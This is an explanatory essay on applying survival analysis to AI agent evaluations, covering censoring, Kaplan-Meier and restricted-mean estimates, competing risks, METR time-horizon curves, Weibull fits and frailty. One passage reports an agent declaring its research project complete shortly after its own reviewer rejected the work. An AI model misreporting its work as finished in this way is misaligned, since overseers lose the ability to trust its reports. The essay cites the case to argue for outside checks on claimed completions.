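Tests of long-running agents usually end before every run has failed, which leaves the unfinished runs right-censored. Vending-Bench's message limit has this effect, and so can a budget. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) describes an organisation whose employees sometimes stop agents before a task is complete, and which can continue only some of the stopped runs. Other tests have a time limit, such as the four hours agents had to build simulations of living tissue in *Morpheus.AI* (2026). Only 4 of 225 runs by GPT-6.1 Sol reached that limit, so very few were censored.

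Benchmarks often score an unfinished run as a failure. *CheckerBench* (2026), which asks agents to write programs that find bugs in code, applied cut-offs of 10 to 50 minutes to existing records and counted unfinished runs as unsuccessful. That makes sense for measuring how many runs finish within 30 minutes, but it would be a mistake for estimating how long agents last, because a run still working at minute 30 has not yet failed.

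### Five runs, three failures

Suppose an operator tests an agent in five runs. Three fail, on days 18, 60 and 102. The operator ends the other two on days 150 and 200, for reasons unrelated to how they are going.

The average of the three failure times is 60 days, but this leaves out the two longest runs. Counting the cut-offs as failures gives an average of 106 days, which is also too low, because neither of those runs had failed. If the operator had let them run longer, the second average would have risen without any change in the agent.

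The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each run for as long as the operator observed it. At every failure, it multiplies the survival estimate by the share of runs at risk that got through:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t.

Here d is the number of failures at that time, and n is the number of runs still under observation just before it.

| Day | Event | Runs at risk | Estimated survival |
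|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Failure | 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 60 | Failure | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 102 | Failure | 3 | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| 150 | Cut-off | 2 | 0.4 |
| 200 | Cut-off | 1 | 0.4 |

The estimated median life is 102 days, when the curve drops below 0.5. After day 200 there is no estimate at all.

Both cut-offs come after the last failure here, so the curve is the share of runs that have not yet failed. The method is more useful when a run is cut off before the last failure. If the second run had lost its funding on day 60 instead of failing, it would still count among the five runs at risk on day 18, but not among the three at risk on day 102. Estimated survival would fall to 0.8 on day 18 and to 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.53, on day 102. Treating the loss of funding as a failure would give 0.4, and discarding the run would give 0.5.

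With five runs, all these estimates are very uncertain. In the original example, two of five runs survived past day 102, and an exact 95% interval for that share is 5% to 85%.

### Restricted mean survival time

The Kaplan-Meier curve in the example never reaches zero, so it doesn't give a mean lifetime. According to *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting*, estimating the full mean from a curve like this requires extrapolation. The restricted mean avoids the problem by stopping at a chosen time. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as average survival up to that time, which is the area under the survival curve. For the first 150 days of the example, this is

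18 × 1 + 42 × 0.8 + 42 × 0.6 + 48 × 0.4 = 96 days.

A run therefore works for an average of 96 of its first 150 days. An operator can compare two scaffolds by subtracting one restricted mean from the other, without assuming anything about the shape of the hazard. Both means must use the same time limit, because the same five runs give a mean of 116 days when the limit is day 200.

### What a constant hazard adds

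If the hazard is a constant λ, a run that fails at time t contributes λ·exp(−λt) to the likelihood of the data, and a run cut off at time t contributes exp(−λt). Multiplying the five terms gives λ³·exp(−530λ), because three runs failed and all five lasted 530 days in total. This is largest when λ = 3/530, so the estimated mean life is 530/3, or about 177 days.

The 95% interval for the mean time to failure is about 60 to 860 days. If the true mean were 60 days, the operator would expect almost nine failures in 530 days and would see three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were 860 days, the operator would expect 0.6 failures and would see three or more 2.5% of the time. The operator therefore cannot tell from these five runs whether the agent lasts two months or more than two years on average.

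The same reasoning works when nothing has failed. The chance of no failures in a total time T is exp(−λT), which drops to 5% when λT is about 3. An analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T, a result known as the rule of three. If five runs each last 100 days without failing, the upper bound on the rate is 3/500, or 0.006 per day, and the lower bound on the mean life is about 167 days. At a rate of 0.006 per day, the next run would still have a 45% chance of failing within 100 days. Showing with the same confidence that the mean life is at least 1,000 days would take a total of 3,000 days without a failure. Those days can come from many short runs only if the hazard is constant.

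### Why five runs cannot settle the shape

Fitting a Weibull curve to the five runs gives a shape k of almost exactly 1, which is a constant hazard. This estimate is too uncertain to show that age doesn't matter. An approximate 95% interval for k, based on how quickly the likelihood drops on either side of the best fit, goes from about 0.3 to 2.3, which includes both steeply falling and steeply rising hazards.

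These values of k lead to very different forecasts for a run that has reached day 200. The best-fitting curve gives the run an 82% chance of lasting another 100 days if k is 0.5, a 57% chance if k is 1, and a 14% chance if k is 2.

Cut-off runs are of limited help in estimating the shape k, because it depends on how failures are spread over time and there are only three failures. By the usual large-sample formula, an analyst would need about 60 observed failures to estimate k to within 20%, assuming failure times follow a Weibull distribution. A hazard that fell for a month and then rose could still produce a fitted k near 1.

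### Cut-offs that depend on how the run is going

All of these estimates assume that censoring is non-informative, meaning that a run that leaves observation would have had the same prospects as similar runs that stay. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states that, for agents, the cut-off time must be independent, given the task, of when the outcome would have become settled. Fixed step and compute budgets meet this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates it.

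In the five-run example, suppose the operator noticed trouble in the second run and stopped it on day 55, five days before it would have failed. An analyst who treats this as ordinary censoring counts two failures in 525 days and estimates a mean life of 262 days instead of 177. The estimate rises only because the operator's intervention removed a failure from the data.

Some test software stops runs this way automatically. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models, ends a run if three turns in a row fail, or if eight in a row end in an error despite changes to the submission. An analyst should count such stops as failures because the agent's failures triggered them.

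Budgets can also cause informative censoring if their unit differs from the clock used in the analysis. *RestoreBench* (2026), which asks agents to repair power-grid calculations, limits both the number of manoeuvres and the wall-clock time. A slow run reaches the time limit after fewer manoeuvres. If runs slow down because they are struggling, the time limit removes those most likely to fail, and the estimated hazard per manoeuvre is too low. *RestoreBench* treats records that end at the time limit as truncated and reports how many manoeuvres were left.

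The analyst cannot tell from the data how long a stopped run would have lasted, but can calculate a range for the estimated mean life. In the example, the estimate is 175 days if the stopped run would have failed on day 55, and 335 days if it would have lasted until day 200.

A better remedy is to continue some of the stopped runs in a sandbox, where they can do no damage. Lotan and colleagues randomly select which runs to continue, with known probabilities. If a run had a one-in-four chance of being continued, its result counts four times, to represent similar runs that were not continued. They study the time until an agent succeeds, but the same weighting works for failures. The estimate gets noisy when the probabilities are small, because a few runs then have most of the total weight.

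### Completion, shutdown and failure

A run that finishes its task can no longer fail at it, so completion is a competing risk, an event that prevents the one under study from happening. Completion differs from a cut-off, which stops a run that could have continued.

Suppose agents working on a task have a constant failure hazard of 0.02 per hour and a constant completion hazard of 0.08 per hour. After 50 hours, about 20% of runs have failed and nearly all the rest have finished. If the analyst treats the completed runs as censored, the Kaplan-Meier curve falls to 37%, which seems to mean that 63% of runs fail. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have interpreted such figures as probabilities in an ideal world where the other events do not exist. Under that interpretation, 63% is the probability that an agent would fail within 50 hours if it could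 not complete the task first.

The share of runs that actually fail by time t is called the cumulative incidence. With time in steps, it is

F_fail(t) = sum over steps j up to t of S(j − 1) × h_fail(j),

where S(j − 1) is the probability that the run has neither failed nor finished before step j, and h_fail(j) is the hazard of failure at that step.

An operator planning a batch of tasks needs the 20% figure. Someone who wants to know how the agent would do in an open-ended role may prefer the 63% figure, but it is valid only if the runs that finished would have failed at the same rate as the others had they continued. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls this kind of independence assumption untestable. It is doubtful for agents, since the runs that finish early were probably going well.

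If a company cancels a project for unrelated reasons, an analyst can treat the project's runs as censored when estimating how long the agent would have lasted. But cancellation is a competing risk when estimating how many runs will end in failure.

Agents can also stop too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. Recording this as a completion would make the agent look more reliable than it was, so the analyst needs an outside check on whether the work is finished.

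### Hazards from run-step data

Kaplan-Meier curves can compare a few groups of runs, but they become awkward when several factors vary at once. A discrete-time hazard model handles this with ordinary logistic regression. The analyst makes one row of data for every step of every run and marks it 1 if the run failed at that step and 0 if it did not, so a censored run has only 0s.

With days as steps, the five-run example becomes 530 rows, three of them marked 1. A model with a single constant gives a hazard of 3/530, or 0.57% per day. The general model is

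log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β·X,

where α(t) describes how the baseline risk changes over time and X contains features of the run, such as its model or scaffold. If α has a separate value for every step and there are no other features, the model reproduces the Kaplan-Meier curve exactly. With few failures, most of those values would correspond to a hazard of zero, so a smooth function of time is more sensible.

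The exponential of β is an odds ratio. When the hazard is low, this is close to the ratio of the hazards themselves.

### An application to 84,540 runs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies these methods to a version of the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waits or claims one marshmallow, which ends the run. An agent that never claims one gets two, and its run is right-censored at step 20.

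The experiment varied four things: whether agents could see what others had done, the age in their instructions (child, adult, senior or none), their stated attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or none), and whether questioning themselves before deciding was required or optional. It ran all 64 combinations on eight small or older models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

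About 82% of runs never claimed. The hazard was 6.2% at the first decision and averaged roughly 0.7% per step after that. Part of this drop could come from differences between conditions, because agents told to act as children or to crave sweets tended to leave early. Repeating runs within each condition, as Zhao recommends for this problem, can show how much of the drop comes from these differences.

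The hazard regression gave these odds ratios for a claim:

| Comparison | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 |
| Liking sweets instead of craving them | 0.45 |
| Neutral instead of craving | 0.26 |
| Self-questioning required instead of optional | 1.10 |
| Isolated instead of seeing others | 0.99 |

If an adult agent's hazard at some step is 1%, an odds ratio of 8.65 means a child agent's hazard at that step is about 8%. The effect of isolation was not statistically significant.

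The pooled figures hide differences between models. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports the same experiment for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, with 19,200 runs that are probably part of the larger dataset. The odds ratio for isolation was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.73 to 0.83, meaning that isolation made Gemini more patient. For the pooled ratio to be 0.99, isolation must have made the other models slightly less patient on average.

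The shape of the hazard also varied by model. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low, nearly flat hazards, and Gemini's was concentrated in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about step 14, which a Weibull curve could not represent. Qwen3-235B's classification is less certain because *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* places it in the nearly flat group in one table and among the early peaks in an appendix.

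The paper gives a median time to claim of about 17 steps among the runs that claimed. This is not a survival median, since most runs never claimed. It also conflicts with the paper's restricted mean of 16.47 steps, which would have to be above 17 if half of all claims had come that late.

These results demonstrate the method well but are weak evidence about long-running work. The rules allowed agents to claim at any time, so a claim is a failure only by the study's definition, and making 20 short decisions is very different from operating for 30 hours.

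### Comparing survival models

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) compared three types of survival model on conversations in which a user repeatedly challenges a correct answer. The event is the language model's first wrong answer, and conversations without one after eight rounds are censored. A Cox model leaves the baseline hazard unspecified and assumes that each feature multiplies it by a constant factor. An accelerated failure time model assumes that features stretch or shrink the time to failure. A random survival forest averages many decision trees, each of which sorts conversations into groups with different survival.

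Li and colleagues tuned the models on 80% of the conversations and tested them once on the rest. The concordance index measures how often a model correctly predicts which of two conversations fails first, and guessing scores 0.5. The integrated Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model type | Concordance index | Integrated Brier score |
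|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.861–0.868 | 0.343–0.344 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.869–0.874 | 0.175–0.187 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The models rank conversations about equally well, but the Cox models' probabilities are much less accurate. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to features whose effect on the hazard changes over time, which violates the Cox assumption of proportional hazards. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Weibull accelerated failure time model also has proportional hazards, yet it scored 0.180. Its hazards are proportional because stretching time by a factor c multiplies a Weibull hazard by c^(−k) at every age.

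The inputs may matter more, because the Cox models used values from each turn, while the accelerated failure time models used summaries of whole conversations, which could include information from after the moment of prediction. One accelerated failure time model had a Brier score of 0.000 in the last round, which is suspiciously good for a forecast. A fair comparison would give every model only what was known at the turn when it made its prediction.

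## Half-life, Weibull and log-logistic models of task success

The best-known claims about how an agent's hazard changes during a run come from data without failure times. METR records whether agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, and other researchers have fitted survival curves to the results, treating task length as if it were time elapsed in a run. The first such analysis concluded that agents fail at a constant rate, and later ones concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on.

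### How METR builds its curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. The shortest are 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take a person between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. People with relevant skills made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Researchers had to estimate the human time for 21 of the tasks.

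Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure, and tasks with a continuous score had a pass mark based on human performance. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted the log-logistic curve p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which gives the probability of success p on a task with human time t. Most authors call it "logistic" because it is logistic in log t. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

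Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p in terms of the 50% horizon h:

T_p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h/4^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h/99^(1/β). Both are calculated from the fitted values of h and β rather than measured separately. METR acknowledges that an agent's 80% horizon can get shorter when the agent improves on tasks it completes only 20% of the time, because the improvement makes the whole curve shallower.

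In January, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though only five of the 31 have measured human times. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

With the new tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

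### A constant hazard

The half-life Ord proposed in May 2025 comes from a simpler curve. Suppose a task is a chain of subtasks, the agent has to complete all of them, and failures are independent. If the agent has a probability q of getting through each minute of human work, it completes a task of t minutes with probability q^t. This is an exponential survival curve with a constant hazard of λ = −ln q per human minute. The way the task is divided doesn't affect the result, so six ten-minute subtasks carry the same total risk as one sixty-minute task.

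The model makes a prediction that METR's curve does not, because it has only one parameter. At the horizon for success rate p, exp(−λT_p) = p, so T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing by the same expression for 50% removes λ:

T_p/T_50 = ln(p)/ln(0.5).

With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, since three tasks in a row with an 80% chance each have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of all succeeding. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

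Ord also converted these ratios into waiting times. A factor of 70 is about six doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, agents should be able to complete tasks with 99% reliability about four years after they can complete them with 50% reliability. METR later estimated that horizons for models released since 2023 double every 131 days, which would shorten the wait to a little over two years.

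Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it was simpler, but he did not run a formal comparison and called for someone to do one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes the same trade-off for mathematics problems. METR's curve doesn't require exponential decay, but it needs an extra parameter for each model.

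A good fit would not show that tasks are sequences of steps in which one failure ends the attempt. Kwa and colleagues state that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake, other than submitting an answer too early. They also read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 model and found that half had failed because the agent abandoned the task prematurely, for instance by submitting a solution without checking it. Many of these agents could presumably have continued. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes, which is a weaker claim than that any mistake ends the attempt.

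The chain model also applies only where longer tasks contain more steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions about videos and found no clear relationship between its success and the length of the relevant footage. A question about an hour of video may need no more steps than one about a minute. Agents' success does fall with task length on METR's software tasks, but it may not in other domains.

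### The measured 80% horizons

Ord's model predicts that 80% horizons will be about three times shorter than 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's analysis, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of four, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But if the hazard were constant and the errors random, some models should have had ratios below three.

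If the 50% time horizon is more than about three times the 80% horizon, success falls more gradually with task length than an exponential curve allows. In METR's formula, a ratio of four corresponds to a slope β of 1, and a ratio of six to a slope of 0.77. METR's average slope is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87, in the formula's units and gives a ratio of about five. For a Weibull curve, the ratio is 3.1^(1/k), so ratios of four to six correspond to a shape k between 0.82 and 0.63. A Weibull curve fitted to these results should therefore have a k below 1.

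Some of the gradual decline may come from errors in the recorded task lengths. If METR lists a task at ten minutes when it takes an hour, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a short task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that researchers' estimates are a little less accurate. Errors of this size make the fitted curve shallower and so widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

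Estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much noise in the task lengths could matter. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This correction lowers the ratio to about six, which raises the Weibull shape parameter k from about 0.5 to about 0.66. The corrected ratio is still above the three that a constant hazard would require, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

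A few failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so failures on them can make the whole curve shallower. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

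### Weibull fits

In January 2026, Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard of failure fell as a task went on. The value of k was about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people who attempted the same tasks. Larger and more accurate models had lower hazards overall, but their values of k were no lower than those of weaker models.

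Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to survive the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps making random errors throughout. He suggests that developers may need to train agents whose hazard falls faster with time, because building larger models has so far only lowered its overall level. In the newer results he added in February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar overall level of hazard to humans but still had a higher k.

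The human figure is weak evidence for this. Many of the human failures in METR's data had little to do with task length. According to Kwa and colleagues, some people lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. If such failures happen on short tasks as well as long ones, success depends less on length, and the fitted k is lower. The human curve also pools people of different abilities, whereas each agent has its own curve.

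Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the comparison depends only on fit. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models, and METR's for seven. METR's curve fitted slightly better in a combined analysis of all the models.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord changed his mind in February because the Weibull parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him. Ord noted that a Weibull curve always fits at least as well as an exponential one, because the exponential is the special case where k = 1.

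Fourteen models with k below 1 are much weaker evidence than fourteen independent experiments would be, because the models all attempted largely the same tasks. If those tasks have inaccurate times, or if the shorter ones are unusually hard for their length, every model's k will be too low.

Ord describes the values of k as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range Hamilton gives for leading models. He was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. He had expected its k to be close to the human value because it had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. Ord suggests that there may be too little data to estimate k for any one model.

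Later work supports this explanation. METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted various curves to the rest, and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. A version of its own curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, though the Weibull curve and most other versions of METR's curve did about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Differences in k between models may therefore be mostly noise.

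A shared slope would also explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the original data. If the curve keeps its shape while its scale grows, the horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor.

### Predictions at 99% reliability

Because all of these curves fit well around the 50% horizon, the choice between them matters most for tasks that are much shorter or longer. For a Weibull curve, Ord's ratio becomes

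T_99/T_50 = (ln(0.99)/ln(0.5))^(1/k) = 0.0145^(1/k).

If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and k = 1, its 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 600 minutes, or 8.7 minutes. If k = 0.6, the ratio shrinks to 0.00086, and the 99% horizon is 31 seconds. The table applies the same formulas to other values of k and to METR's curve with its average slope.

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
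|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (k = 1) | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5.4 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.87 | 2.0 hours | 3 minutes | 23% |

At a given 50% horizon, a lower k makes an agent worse at tasks shorter than that horizon and better at longer ones. A high k is therefore better for work that needs 99% reliability, while a low k is better for a 40-hour task that can be retried several times. The 99% horizon differs by a factor of ten between Ord's k of 0.6 and the top of Hamilton's range.

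Ord reports that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's. Hamilton puts the gap at 10 times, presumably at 99% reliability, and 100 times at 99.9% (he writes "99.9%" for both). In the table, the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and METR's curve differ by a factor of six. With the same k, a factor of 20 would require a METR slope of about 1.13, well above its average. The gap therefore depends heavily on the fitted values, though the 99% horizon is very uncertain in every version of the comparison. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he acknowledges that the data don't settle the matter.

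All of these curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, which may be false. METR cites research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, and it tried a version of its curve that capped success at 99.5%. That cap would cut the 99% horizon in the table's exponential row from 8.7 minutes to 4.4. An agent that failed at least 1.1% of tasks at every length would have no 99% horizon.

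METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while its whole current set has 228 tasks. The share of tasks with errors would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### From tasks to runs

In METR's data, agents succeed less often at longer tasks, but the decline is more gradual than an exponential curve predicts. The claim that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works is an inference from that pattern.

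Suppose an agent's results match the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of ten hours. It completes 84% of one-hour tasks, 77% of two-hour tasks, 52% of nine-hour tasks and 50% of ten-hour tasks. If these were the survival rates of a single group of runs, 9% of the runs that survived the first hour would fail in the second, but only 4% of those that survived nine hours would fail in the tenth, so the hazard would have roughly halved. But the rates come from different tasks, so the calculation works only if the first nine hours of a ten-hour task are as risky as a complete nine-hour task.

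METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer, from single-step questions to research projects. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates at the boundary between the single-step questions and HCAST. Hamilton acknowledges that human time and difficulty are too closely linked in the data to separate.

Nguyen and Fithian let the difficulty curve bend instead of assuming a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Across 26 models, they found that the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs again. If this were a survival curve, agents would face almost no risk of failure between 2 and 30 minutes and more risk after that, so the hazard would be neither constant nor steadily falling. A likelier explanation is that human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range.

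Ord raised another possibility, frailty, in a footnote to his 2025 paper. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the overall hazard can seem to fall even though it is constant within each task.

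## How differences between tasks and runs imitate a falling hazard

The effect in Ord's footnote is well known in demography. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in how prone they are to die. Frail people tend to die first and leave sturdier survivors, so the population's death rate rises more slowly than each person's risk. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age.

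### Two constant hazards with a falling average

Suppose 1,000 runs start. Half have a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour, half have a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour, and nobody can tell which are which. An analyst sees only the average hazard of the runs still going:

average hazard = [0.01·exp(−0.01t) + 0.2·exp(−0.2t)] / [exp(−0.01t) + exp(−0.2t)].

Lindqvist (2021), in *Heterogeneity*, uses the same formula for a batch of electronic components, half of which last ten times as long as the rest.

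| Hour | Sturdy runs left | Fragile runs left | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 476 | 184 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 452 | 68 | 0.035 |
| 24 | 393 | 4 | 0.012 |

The average hazard falls by almost 90% in a day, even though each run's hazard stays constant. A Weibull curve through the survival rates at 10 and 24 hours (52% and 40%) has a shape parameter k of 0.39, close to the 0.37 Hamilton found for people.

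Vaupel and Zhang, in *Attrition in heterogeneous cohorts*, describe a general rule for how fast this happens. At any age,

change in average hazard = average change in individual hazards − variance of individual hazards,

where both terms on the right cover only the survivors. In the example, individual hazards don't change and their variance at the start is 0.095², so the average begins to fall by about 0.009 per hour every hour. If each run's hazard instead rose by 0.005 every hour, the average would still fall at first, and an analyst who looked only at the average would get the direction wrong.

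Vaupel and Yashin (1985) give everyday examples in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. Released convicts reoffend less often as time passes, but this doesn't show that any of them is gradually reforming. Some may have reformed before their release, while the others soon return to prison. Divorce rates rise and then fall with the length of a marriage. This could happen if a few marriages were immune to divorce and all the others grew steadily more likely to end in it.

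The falling average is still the right figure for some forecasts. If an operator can't tell the runs apart, a run that has reached hour 24 is 99% likely to be sturdy, so it has a 90% chance of lasting another ten hours, compared with 52% for a new run.

The average predicts the effect of an intervention less well. About 95% of the runs that fail at the very start are fragile. If the operator could rescue and resume one of these early failures, it would last another 9.5 hours on average, whereas a new run picked at random would last 52.5 hours. Vaupel and colleagues similarly concluded that standard methods overestimate how much health and safety measures would increase people's life expectancy.

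### Frailty of the task, the run and the environment

A run in the example may be fragile because of its task. A bug report that omits the steps needed to reproduce the bug makes every attempt at a repair riskier, and starting again doesn't help. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) represents this kind of frailty as a number θ that multiplies the cumulative hazard, so the survival curve for a task with θ = 2 is the square of the curve for θ = 1. The event in that paper is completion, so a high θ means that agents finish the task quickly. Agents' completion times on a task are independent given θ, but they appear correlated because θ is hidden.

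Frailty can also differ between runs of the same task. In one run, an agent might choose an unsuitable database in the first ten minutes and struggle with it until the run fails, while in another it chooses a better one. Evaluations at Princeton University suggest that runs can diverge considerably. Agents chose similar types of action each time they repeated a task, but in a different order and with very different amounts of computation.

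A run that becomes fragile after a bad decision in hour three is hard to distinguish in practice from one that was fragile from the start. *A duality in aging* (1994) found that several models fitted old-age mortality in Sweden equally well, whether they assumed fixed genetic differences or a susceptibility that people acquire over time. Both assumptions led to the same form of death rate. Failure times alone may therefore not show when a run became fragile, and an analyst would have to read the transcripts.

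The environment can make runs fragile too. An unreliable hosting company or a website that keeps blocking automated visitors affects every run that depends on it, even if their tasks differ.

The effect of a restart depends on which of these causes is responsible. Suppose the operator in the example restarts a run at hour 24. If the run's hazard depends on the task, the new run has the same hazard as the old one. If it depends on early decisions, the operator has replaced a run that was almost certainly sturdy with one that has an even chance of being fragile. If it depends on the environment, the restart changes the hazard only if the environment also changes.

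Researchers can separate the three by running each task several times on different days and with different hosting companies. Task frailty makes runs of the same task have similar outcomes across days and hosts. Environmental frailty makes runs that share a day or a host have similar outcomes. Any remaining differences between runs of the same task in the same conditions come from the runs themselves or from chance.

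### METR's curve as a mixture

METR's success curve combines many tasks, so task frailty affects its shape. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less is exactly what results from averaging constant-hazard curves with different rates. The case β = 1 is easy to check. Let each task have a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average of exp(−λt) over all tasks is then

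S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h),

which is METR's curve with a slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of h. If the horizon is ten hours, the average hazard falls from 0.1 per hour at the start to 0.05 at hour ten and 0.025 at hour thirty, while the hazard within each task stays constant.

If β is above 1, the hazard of the log-logistic curve rises at first, which a mixture of constant hazards cannot produce. METR's average slope is about 0.87, which is below 1, so a mixture of constant hazards remains possible.

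Zhao then lets the hazard within each task rise or fall. Each task has a cumulative hazard of

Z × (t/s)^k,

where the shape k is the same for all tasks and the frailty Z differs between them. A log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k of at least β. Lower values are impossible because of what they imply for very short tasks. As t shrinks, METR's curve predicts that the failure rate shrinks in proportion to t^β. With a lower k, it could shrink no faster than t^k, so agents would fail short tasks too often to match the curve.

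A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the curve more precise but could not show which of the three is correct.

The same limit applies to the Weibull fits. If the fitted shape is 0.6, the shape within each task could be 0.6 or higher. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards that differed widely from task to task. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53, lower than the roughly 0.6 that led Ord to conclude that hazards fall.

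### How much tasks of the same length differ

Frailty can mislead an analyst this badly only if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and the tasks in METR's set seem to. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) treated the tasks like exam questions, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty that depended on human time plus a random component. According to Moss, a sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for AI as a typical task that takes humans 22 times as long.

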